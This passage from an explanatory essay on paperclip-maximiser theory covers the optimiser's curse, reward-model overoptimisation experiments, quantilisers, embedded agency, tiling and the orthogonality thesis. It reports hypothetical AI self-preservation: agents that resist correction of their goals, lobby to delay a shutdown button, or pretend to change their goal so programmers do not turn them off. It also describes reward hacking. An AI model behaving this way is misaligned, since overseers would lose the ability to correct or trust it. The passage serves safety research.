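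$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 1/2, as in the earlier example. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that values vary more than errors, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. It is −1/4 when *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so higher scores go with lower values. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the value is smallest. Strong selection then drives the value to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

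### Errors about the world and errors about the goal

A maximiser's estimates can be wrong because its world model mispredicts a plan's effects, or because its utility function poorly represents what the designer wanted. Search exploits both kinds of error, but their consequences differ.

Suppose the paperclip agent's model wrongly predicts that its machines can run at ten times their normal speed without overheating. Plans that run the machines too fast will get the highest scores, so the search will find them. The machines burn out, and the agent makes fewer paperclips than it expected. The plan has failed by the agent's own standard, so the agent has evidence that its model is wrong and a reason to correct it, if it can still act.

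Even rare errors like this can matter. If the model badly overestimates one plan in 10,000, an agent that picks a plan at random will almost never choose one of those plans. An agent that compares 8,000 independent plans has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one, and it will choose that plan if the overestimate is large enough. The robot planner V-JEPA 2 scored 8,000 candidates for each movement.

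Now suppose the model is accurate, but the utility function counts any short piece of bent wire as a paperclip. The best plan is to make tiny hooks that can't hold paper. The agent gets exactly the score it predicted, so it has no evidence that anything is wrong, and better forecasting would only help it make more hooks. (An agent that tampers with its reward is a special case of this.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study errors about the goal on their own by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. They prove a lower bound on the information about the designer's preferences that a stand-in must contain if maximising it is to be safe:

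$$\text{bits needed}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\times D$$

Here *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. *D* measures the gap between an acceptable result and the result of maximising an arbitrary goal. In this model, the danger comes from the agent's competence, because random behaviour achieves too little to do harm.

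How worrying this is depends on the numbers. If *p* is one in a million, an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Many training sets are far larger. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was unattainable. Their proof also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about others, or at least about those outside the same group of similar outcomes. Human preferences are probably more regular than this.

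More encouragingly, the same paper proves that, under a mild condition, optimising some stand-in by a limited amount does better than an agent that knows nothing, however little information the designer supplies.

### Experiments with language models

The simplest experiments use a method called best-of-N. A language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The reward model stands in for the goal, and increasing N makes the search stronger.

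Measuring what people prefer takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning.

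Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to measure how much additional data helps. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and tested each model on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score that search could reach grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest model, this rule explained 99 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for a straight line in M. The returns from additional data are therefore very small, since 500 times as much data raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent.

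Their theory gives a reason. If the values of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over the original model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K measures how far the search moves the system from its original behaviour, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N, so increasing N stops helping once log N exceeds the second term. After that, only more data can raise the limit.

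Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured correct answers instead of a gold score. A model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three reasoning tests, and a reward model chose among up to 512 answers. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and based the penalty on the size of its prediction error, which they took as a sign that an answer was unusual.

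| Test | Reward model: best accuracy at any N | Reward model: N = 512 | Reward model with penalty: N = 512 | Penalty alone: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, the widest search with the reward model alone got almost everything wrong. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked much better, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the penalty only on school mathematics. These are small models, and a better reward model might delay the decline, but the results show that it can be severe at search sizes people use.

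An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the true value of the chosen answer can rise before it falls as search gets stronger. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A single answer is worth 0.74 on average. The best-scoring of five is worth 0.84, because the search usually finds the first answer and rarely the third. The best-scoring of 100 is worth only 0.47, because the third answer has an 87 per cent chance of being among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under common conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger.

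Best-of-N can return only answers that the original model might have written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the method's chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the model is to write it and on the number of attempts. An agent that constructs plans deliberately doesn't have this protection.

### Turner's case against searching for high ratings

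Turner, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, objects to two designs. In one, an agent looks for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. In the other, designers fix a utility function and the agent searches all possible plans for the one that maximises it, which is the recipe for a maximiser. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any evaluator that people can build will give some bad plans high ratings.
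2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so a few of them will fool the evaluator badly.
3. An agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for exactly those plans.
4. The designers would therefore need an evaluator that no plan can fool, and Turner doubts that anyone can build one.

For example, if the evaluator is a simulation of a wise person reading each plan, the top-rated plan could be a text that manipulates the reader into approving it. By contrast, an engineer who wants a bridge to stand up doesn't look for the blueprint most likely to fool the inspector, and she would be worried if she found she had drawn it.

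How much damage this does depends on how large the evaluator's worst mistakes are. With normal, independent errors, the maximiser keeps doing better as it searches more, so Turner's argument holds only if errors are heavy-tailed or otherwise concentrated in bad plans. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. Scores for ordinary text looked light-tailed, and one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an algorithm to search for text with an extremely high score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, and was so strange that a language model would almost never write it. This is some evidence against huge overestimates, but it comes from fairly small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of value.

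In the discussion of Turner's post, one critic replied that people will still need a safe way to get the benefits of planning. Turner answered that he does not reject planning. He objects to an agent that tries to satisfy an evaluator that values diamonds, when the agent could value diamonds itself. An agent that valued diamonds would count a plan that merely fooled it as a failure, because the plan would produce no diamonds, and it could steer its search away from such plans.

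Critics respond that any agent that plans must compare its plans, and that the comparison can be wrong. Turner's distinction helps most with errors about the world, which the agent has its own reasons to avoid. It helps less if the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the designer's, because the agent would then see nothing wrong with a plan that the designer would call an exploit.

### Correcting the estimates

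A maximiser with well-calibrated probabilities would not suffer from the optimiser's curse, because its estimate for each plan would already be the plan's average true value given all its evidence, including how high the raw score was. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the corrected estimates are right, considering more options can't make the agent do worse on average, since it could always ignore the extra options.

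The correction works even for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, an option's expected true value rises with its raw score to a peak of about 1, at a score between 3 and 4, and then falls towards zero. An agent that knew this would choose an option scoring 3.6 over one scoring 180. It would gain about 1 on average instead of 0.03, but searching further would add almost nothing.

To correct its estimates, an agent needs to know how its errors behave, which is difficult. If it knows that its error variance is 1, and its estimates across many options have a variance of 2, it can infer that the true values have a variance of 1 and that it should halve its estimates. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that he and a co-author published a similar correction a year after Smith and Winkler. He says both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which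 estimates the spread of values from the whole set of options. But extreme errors are rare, so ordinary experience includes too few of them to show clearly how heavy the tail of the error distribution is.

The agent can also gather more information before it acts. If it evaluates the best-looking of 1,000 options again, with an independent error, the second estimate will average 2.3 instead of 4.6. In the factory, it could run one machine at high speed for an hour before committing the rest.

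Neither remedy corrects a mistaken goal by itself. A second count of the wire hooks would give the same total as the first. Even an agent that treats its utility function only as evidence of the goal needs another source of evidence. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. They note that their theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance.

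### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search with a design called the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer chooses a fraction *q* and a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that the distribution allows.

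Taylor proves that a quantiliser's expected harm, counting any harm that the utility function leaves out, is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This is because keeping only the top tenth of the distribution (*q* = 0.1) can make an action at most ten times as likely as before. For example, suppose one human plan in 10,000 does hidden damage of 1,000,000, for an average of 100 per plan. A quantiliser that uses the top 10 per cent does average damage of at most 1,000, and one that uses the top 1 per cent at most 10,000. A maximiser might choose the damaging plan every time, for an average of 1,000,000. The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are damaging.

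A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top-ranked options, searches less strongly than an agent that takes the option with the highest estimate. With normally distributed values and errors, a random option from the top 10 per cent has an average true value of 1.2, and one from the top 1 per cent has 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the highest-ranked of 10,000 options. With the heavy-tailed errors, the order reverses, and the averages are 0.7 for the top 10 per cent, 0.2 for the top 1 per cent and 0.03 for the highest-ranked option. A quantiliser is therefore most useful when the designer suspects that the estimates contain large errors but can't describe them.

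The same limit applies to brilliant plans. If a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of thinking of a plan, a quantiliser that uses the top 10 per cent has at most a one-in-100-billion chance of choosing it. A superintelligent quantiliser that starts from human behaviour would therefore mostly choose the better actions that a person might plausibly take.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. If the agent quantilises ten actions, each from the top 10 per cent, a sequence can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution of actions. Quantilising once over complete policies would avoid this, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution of policies. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and that everything depends on the choice of distribution. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, said in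 a comment there that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a maximiser to do the work. A quantiliser is less likely to do this if people rarely would, because building a maximiser would then have a low probability in the trusted distribution.

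## Can such an agent reason about itself and keep its goal?

An agent that can build another agent can also rebuild itself, but the formula for expected value leaves this out. It compares actions by their effects on the world, on the assumption that the agent will still exist afterwards and choose by the same rule. A real paperclip maximiser would be an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. It would run on a computer that a fire could destroy, a thief could copy or an engineer could reprogram.

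### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. AIXI isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out that they can't contain another agent like it either.

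AIXI can learn that an action would cut off its rewards, because a computable environment can behave that way. But it can't represent a change in how it chooses. Its formula uses the best action at every future step, so it assumes that it will always plan well. Suppose a paperclip agent that plans like this makes 100 paperclips a day and has 100 days left. It could sell half its processors for enough wire to make 1,000 more, but it would then plan worse and make only 60 a day. Selling would leave it with 7,000 paperclips instead of 10,000, but the agent sells because it expects to end up with 11,000.

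The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one sequence that a single program might produce. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. In one extremely simple environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. A person would soon notice the pattern, but for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct digit keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount.

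Joint AIXI treats its actions as data, so each action shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it, even if they are wrong about the percepts. However, the theorem assumes that an adversary picks an uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody has settled whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

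### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the agent hypotheses about whole universes, including the agent's own decision process. The agent's predictions are sure to become accurate if one of these hypotheses is true, but this is hard to arrange when two agents predict each other. Suppose agent A has a list of policies that B might follow, and B's best policy isn't on it. Adding that policy changes A's predictions, which may change A's own best policy to one that isn't on B's list. Adding that one to B's list can change B's best policy again, and so on.

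The agents need a list that contains the best policies of agents who use the list. Researchers at MIRI found such a list for agents like AIXI, using a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. The 2025 paper constructs a predictor with a similar property for agents that treat themselves as part of the universe.

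These agents can cooperate with their copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. On the causal reading of expected value, defecting is better whatever the other agent does. An embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If it thinks the other agent will make the same choice with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*). It cooperates if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. (If the numbers were paperclips, two paperclip maximisers wouldn't need this reasoning. Each would want the highest total, and cooperating always raises the total.)

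Hypotheses also get more weight if they describe universes with similar agents, because these universes take fewer bits to describe. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, whereas two copies of one such agent take little more than 1,000.

No computer can run these agents, and they predict one another consistently only because they all use the same oracle. A practical approximation would probably leave the true universe out of its hypotheses, and it is unclear how much worse its predictions would then be. Dogmatic priors, which can stop AIXI from ever trying a new action, are a greater danger for embedded agents, which may take any departure from their usual policy as evidence that they live in a universe with low rewards. The paper also leaves open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision procedure or its goals.

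### Why an agent would keep its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would try to protect its goal from change. In a well-known illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and he can foresee what he would do after taking it.

A paperclip maximiser would judge a new goal by how many paperclips it led to, as Häggström argued about the goal of preserving ecosystems. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of switching to thumbtacks. The agent would reject the switch because it would then make fewer paperclips, and it would give no weight to the satisfaction it would later get from the thumbtacks.

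Bostrom notes that this applies only to final goals, so the agent will stop buying wire if it finds a better material. He also suggests that for software, keeping the goal may matter more than surviving. A paperclip maximiser might let someone delete it if a copy with the same goal could carry on the work.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of the argument. It distinguishes three kinds of agent.

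| Agent | How it judges the future | How it expects to act later | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function | By its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present utility function | By the policy it will really have | Makes only harmless changes |

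Their example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug because it would then rate every future as perfect. A realistic agent sees that it would then stop trying to win, so it doesn't use the bug. An ignorant agent is indifferent to using the bug because it assumes that it will keep playing as before. The agent that sold its processors was ignorant in this sense.

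The realistic agent gives an action *a* the value

$$Q(a)=E\left[u+\gamma V^{\pi'}\right]$$

Here *u* is the utility of the next step, π′ is the policy the agent will have after doing *a*, V<sup>π′</sup> is the value of following that policy, and γ is the discount. The agent calculates both *u* and V with its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every later policy will choose equally good actions, judged by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually meets. Hibbard had already proved that such an agent won't modify itself if it requires a strict improvement before doing so. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties at random.

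### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. A real agent that wants to keep its goal might still alter it by accident, for instance by retraining itself on new data to improve its forecasts.

The argument also assumes that the agent represents its goal explicitly enough to use it to judge its future self. Many systems have no separate utility function, as Armstrong said of neural networks and people. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. People sometimes even choose to change their values, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

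Where the assumptions hold, the designers may not always want the result. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers meant it to keep learning what its goal should be, it may modify itself to stop learning.

But a designer can remove the motive to resist. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. Each electric car earns 1 point. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby people to press the button later. If lobbying delays the button by one step, the agent loses 2 points and gains 10, so it lobbies. If electric cars instead earn 2 points after the button is pressed, the agent gains nothing from a delay and stops lobbying.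 Holtman designs a safety layer that makes the agent calculate this compensation itself, and proves that the layer works in a large class of environments without hostile forces.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

The argument's remaining assumption is that the agent gains nothing else from the change. Bostrom lists four situations in which it might:

- Signalling: if others can see the agent's goal, a different goal may make them trust it. An agent that wants to make deals could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal.
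- Other agents' preferences: someone may reward or punish the agent for having a certain goal.
- Preferences about its own goals: an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, for example.
- Storage costs: the agent may delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter.

Miller and colleagues develop the first of these with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to turn it off. Promising to respect their wishes won't help, because the programmers know the maximiser would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its utility function to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

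Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of surviving with its old goal, and would make a billion paperclips if it survived, for an expected value of 100 million. With the new goal it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving but would make only half as many, for an expected value of 450 million. The agent judges the change by its old goal, as it did when it refused to switch to thumbtacks, but this time changing scores higher. Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that an agent's changes to itself never affect what it perceives, so it doesn't apply here, where the programmers react to those changes.

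Miller and colleagues say that such changes usually require the agent to care how others treat it, and its goal to be at least partly visible. An agent that could fool the programmers would do better to keep its old goal and pretend to have changed it. They expect no such changes from an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, some from an agent that faces a few powerful others, and drastic ones where many equals compete to survive. In their view, this refutes the claim that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but not the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser therefore remains possible.

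### Trusting a successor

Suppose the paperclip maximiser wants to keep its goal and is designing a more intelligent successor. It can't approve the successor's actions one by one, because predicting them all would require being as intelligent as the successor. It needs general grounds for trusting the successor, for example that it has the same goal and reasons soundly. Researchers call a design that can approve successors of its own kind a tiling agent, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

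Tiling is especially hard for an agent that relies on proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Suppose such an agent designs a successor that uses the same axioms and acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. To approve this design, the first agent has to prove that whatever those axioms prove safe really is safe.

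Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits how far such an agent can trust its own proofs. If a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if X is provable from these axioms, then X is true", it also proves X. An agent that could prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including melting down its own factory.

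The proof uses a sentence L that reads "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. We assumed that the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true", so X is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then X is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, X follows.

The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, that avoid this decline. Each is an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but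 not act, so that the first only has to judge its conclusions. The obstacle extends beyond agents that prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that it also makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and presents two that remain consistent.

### Tiling with probabilities

Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This matters because a maximiser needs only expected values, not proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

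An ordinary maximiser can want to rewrite its decision rule even when its goal stays the same. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she gives it $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary maximiser refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to turn itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, so this case gives it no reason to rewrite its decision rule.

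An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This is easy to prove, but no real agent could work out in advance what to do in every possible situation. Demski and colleagues prove a theorem for a more realistic agent that chooses one response at a time. This agent knows it will use the same rule later, but not what it will choose.

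The more realistic theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent has to know the value of its best later choice before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

The agent must also coordinate its separate choices. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it will press red. It would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

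Computing power is another difficulty. The theorem requires an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and Demski and colleagues say that the framework they would use to do this consistently isn't computationally feasible. Logical induction is an alternative that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies on its early beliefs. Logical induction also has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time. A statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of the statements that have one, so it wouldn't have a probability itself.

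An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces exact knowledge of later values with estimates that improve as the agent learns. It argues that an error of ε in these estimates can make a modification look at most ε better than it is, and that the average error shrinks towards zero. The agent must still either meet conditions on how its choices depend on one another or explore its environment.

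An agent could also trust a successor without a proof, based on tests and experience, as people do when they hand over a company. But small errors could accumulate over many rewrites. For the agent's goal to have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, each rewrite would need a 99.9999 per cent chance of preserving it. An agent that couldn't check its work that well would have a reason to rewrite itself less often, even if that meant becoming more intelligent more slowly.

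## Does an arbitrary goal make an agent less efficient?

A goal makes an agent less efficient if protecting it slows the agent's improvement. According to the strong orthogonality thesis, a goal need not add any difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Arbital illustrates this with people whom aliens pay to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as those people could ever become, even as superintelligences, with the same resources.

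An agent that wants paperclips might make more or fewer of them than an agent that is paid to make them. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they were, and the same defect made it worse at planning. The paid agent would then make more paperclips, because it wouldn't have the defect.

The difficulty of achieving the goal doesn't count, because it affects both agents equally, but the difficulty of continuing to pursue it does. If it were harder to design a trustworthy successor that wanted paperclips than one that wanted everybody to be happy, the strong thesis would be false. According to Arbital, the work on agents that approve their successors shows no sign of this, since every design so far leaves the utility function unspecified.

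### Pursuing science and resources as means

One objection is that agents who value resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents who only want them for something else, so the most capable agents would all be hoarders. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies by comparing a paperclip maximiser with an agent whose final goal is to hoard resources.

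Both agents might decide to send probes to other stars. Each would have to gather materials, lay rails for a cart full of titanium, and move the right levers, without letting any step spoil a later one. Nearly all the thinking goes into designing probes and factories, which is the same for both agents. The paperclip maximiser only has to check one more thing, which is whether it can still turn the matter it collects into paperclips.

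Chess programs work in a similar way. They look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, and protect the queen when that helps. They would play worse if one part tried to protect the queen and another tried to control the centre, whatever the consequences.

This argument is convincing for an agent that can work out what science and resources are good for. An agent with less foresight might do better with a built-in liking for them. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to study whether built-in curiosity helps in this way.

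In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose between three gambling machines with unknown odds, rewarding it only for winning. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best machine scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.04 when the odds changed after every round, which left nothing useful to learn, and to about zero when its memory was very short.

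The trained model therefore explored in order to win. But it had learned from records of random play, so the researchers had already done the exploring that training required. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that when exploring means giving up reward early on, agents trained by similar methods to maximise their total reward can get stuck and never learn to explore.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a limited agent can serve its designer's goal better if its own reward differs from that goal. Designers often reward curiosity, with mixed results. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* reports that a curiosity bonus helps in games where rewards are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but doesn't consistently beat simple methods, such as occasionally acting at random, across Atari games. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell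 note that such bonuses can also mislead an agent into staring at a noisy television screen.

These results show that built-in curiosity can help a limited agent, but not that paperclips are a worse goal than any other. A designer could give the same curiosity to an agent designed to make paperclips and to one designed to work for pay. But the paperclip agent would no longer be a pure maximiser, because it would sometimes choose knowledge over paperclips.

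Arbital argues that a competent agent would check its plans against its final goal even if this took 5 per cent more computation. It would gain nothing by building helpers that used less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back. This explains why a paperclip maximiser wouldn't turn itself into a hoarder, but not how well it would compete against a hoarder that someone else had built.

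### Christiano and Yudkowsky on how much efficiency is enough

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this in the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally good technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard that rules out a permanent 5 per cent penalty, because the maximiser's relative efficiency has to approach 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated.

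Christiano thought that 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was much too high even if 50 per cent efficiency was enough, though he would then call it "very likely". He suggested three ways it might fail:

- **Processes that spread themselves.** A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which become good at multiplying rather than at serving the agent's goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence might be able to let them compete and save some of that effort.
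- **Goals about inputs.** Some useful algorithms may naturally optimise what the agent senses. Redirecting them towards facts about the outside world, such as the number of paperclips, might always use up a fixed fraction of the agent's resources.
- **Carrying the goal around.** If medium-sized parts of the agent can't do useful work without some information about its goal, a complicated goal takes up more space in each part than a simple one. The agent could store a short pointer to the full description, but even the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

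The third inefficiency depends on how often the agent has to consult its goal. A million-bit description of a paperclip would fill a millionth of a trillion-bit memory. If the agent needed a copy in every ten-million-bit part of its memory, the copies would fill a tenth of it. Arbital's example of the rails suggests that most parts wouldn't need a copy, since an agent can lay track without thinking about what the titanium is for.

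Christiano presented these as possibilities, and said his more general point was how little anyone understands such systems. He also thought that pursuing human values was more likely than pursuing paperclips to make an agent less efficient.

Yudkowsky asked whether a 5 per cent penalty would put an agent with human values at much of a disadvantage. Christiano answered with a simple model of a race between two projects, in which the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, and follows a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. This means that about two-thirds of projects would have between half and twice the typical productivity. The chance that the project with the handicap wins is then

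$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)\approx 0.48$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The handicap costs the project only about two percentage points because luck matters much more than efficiency. Changing the assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

| Version of the race | Chance that the less efficient project wins |
|---|---|
| Christiano's assumptions | 48% |
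| It is 50% as efficient | 24% |
| It is 10% as efficient | 1% |
| It is 95% as efficient, but luck varies by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2 | 35% |
| It is 95% as efficient, and luck averages out over 100 independent stages | 30% |
| The same, over 1,000 stages | 5% |

Christiano noted that a handicap matters more if luck averages out over time or there are more competitors. Taking his other views into account, he estimated the total loss from a 5 per cent handicap at perhaps tenths of a percentage point, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worried more that people would judge a method to be 10 per cent as effective as its rivals when it was 0.0001 per cent as effective. He therefore preferred to aim for a method as effective as its rivals unless that proved impossible.

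### The obliqueness thesis

The strong thesis seems to assume that an agent's goal is separate from the rest of its thinking. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilisers, disputes this in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She reads the strong thesis as implying that an agent's program is about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal. If so, no goal fits a given level of intelligence better than any other goal with a description of the same length.

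Taylor also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks goals tend to change as agents become more intelligent, but don't all become the same. She very roughly guesses that the truth is close to the diagonality thesis, though she admits she can't say exactly what she is measuring.

One of Taylor's arguments is that a difference in beliefs can have the same effect on an agent's choices as a difference in values. Suppose an agent thinks that hypotheses A and B are equally likely, and values every paperclip equally. A second agent thinks A has a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, but values a paperclip four times as much if B is true. Both agents give A and B equal weight when calculating expected value, because for the second agent 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. They therefore make the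 same choices, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which beliefs and values each had. Taylor argues that if intelligence changes beliefs, it will probably change values too.

She supports this with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, so their probabilities remain partly free, as a goal would be. But the system still changes those probabilities as it reasons, to make them more consistent. If designers represented utility by symbols in such a system, its judgements about utility would change too.

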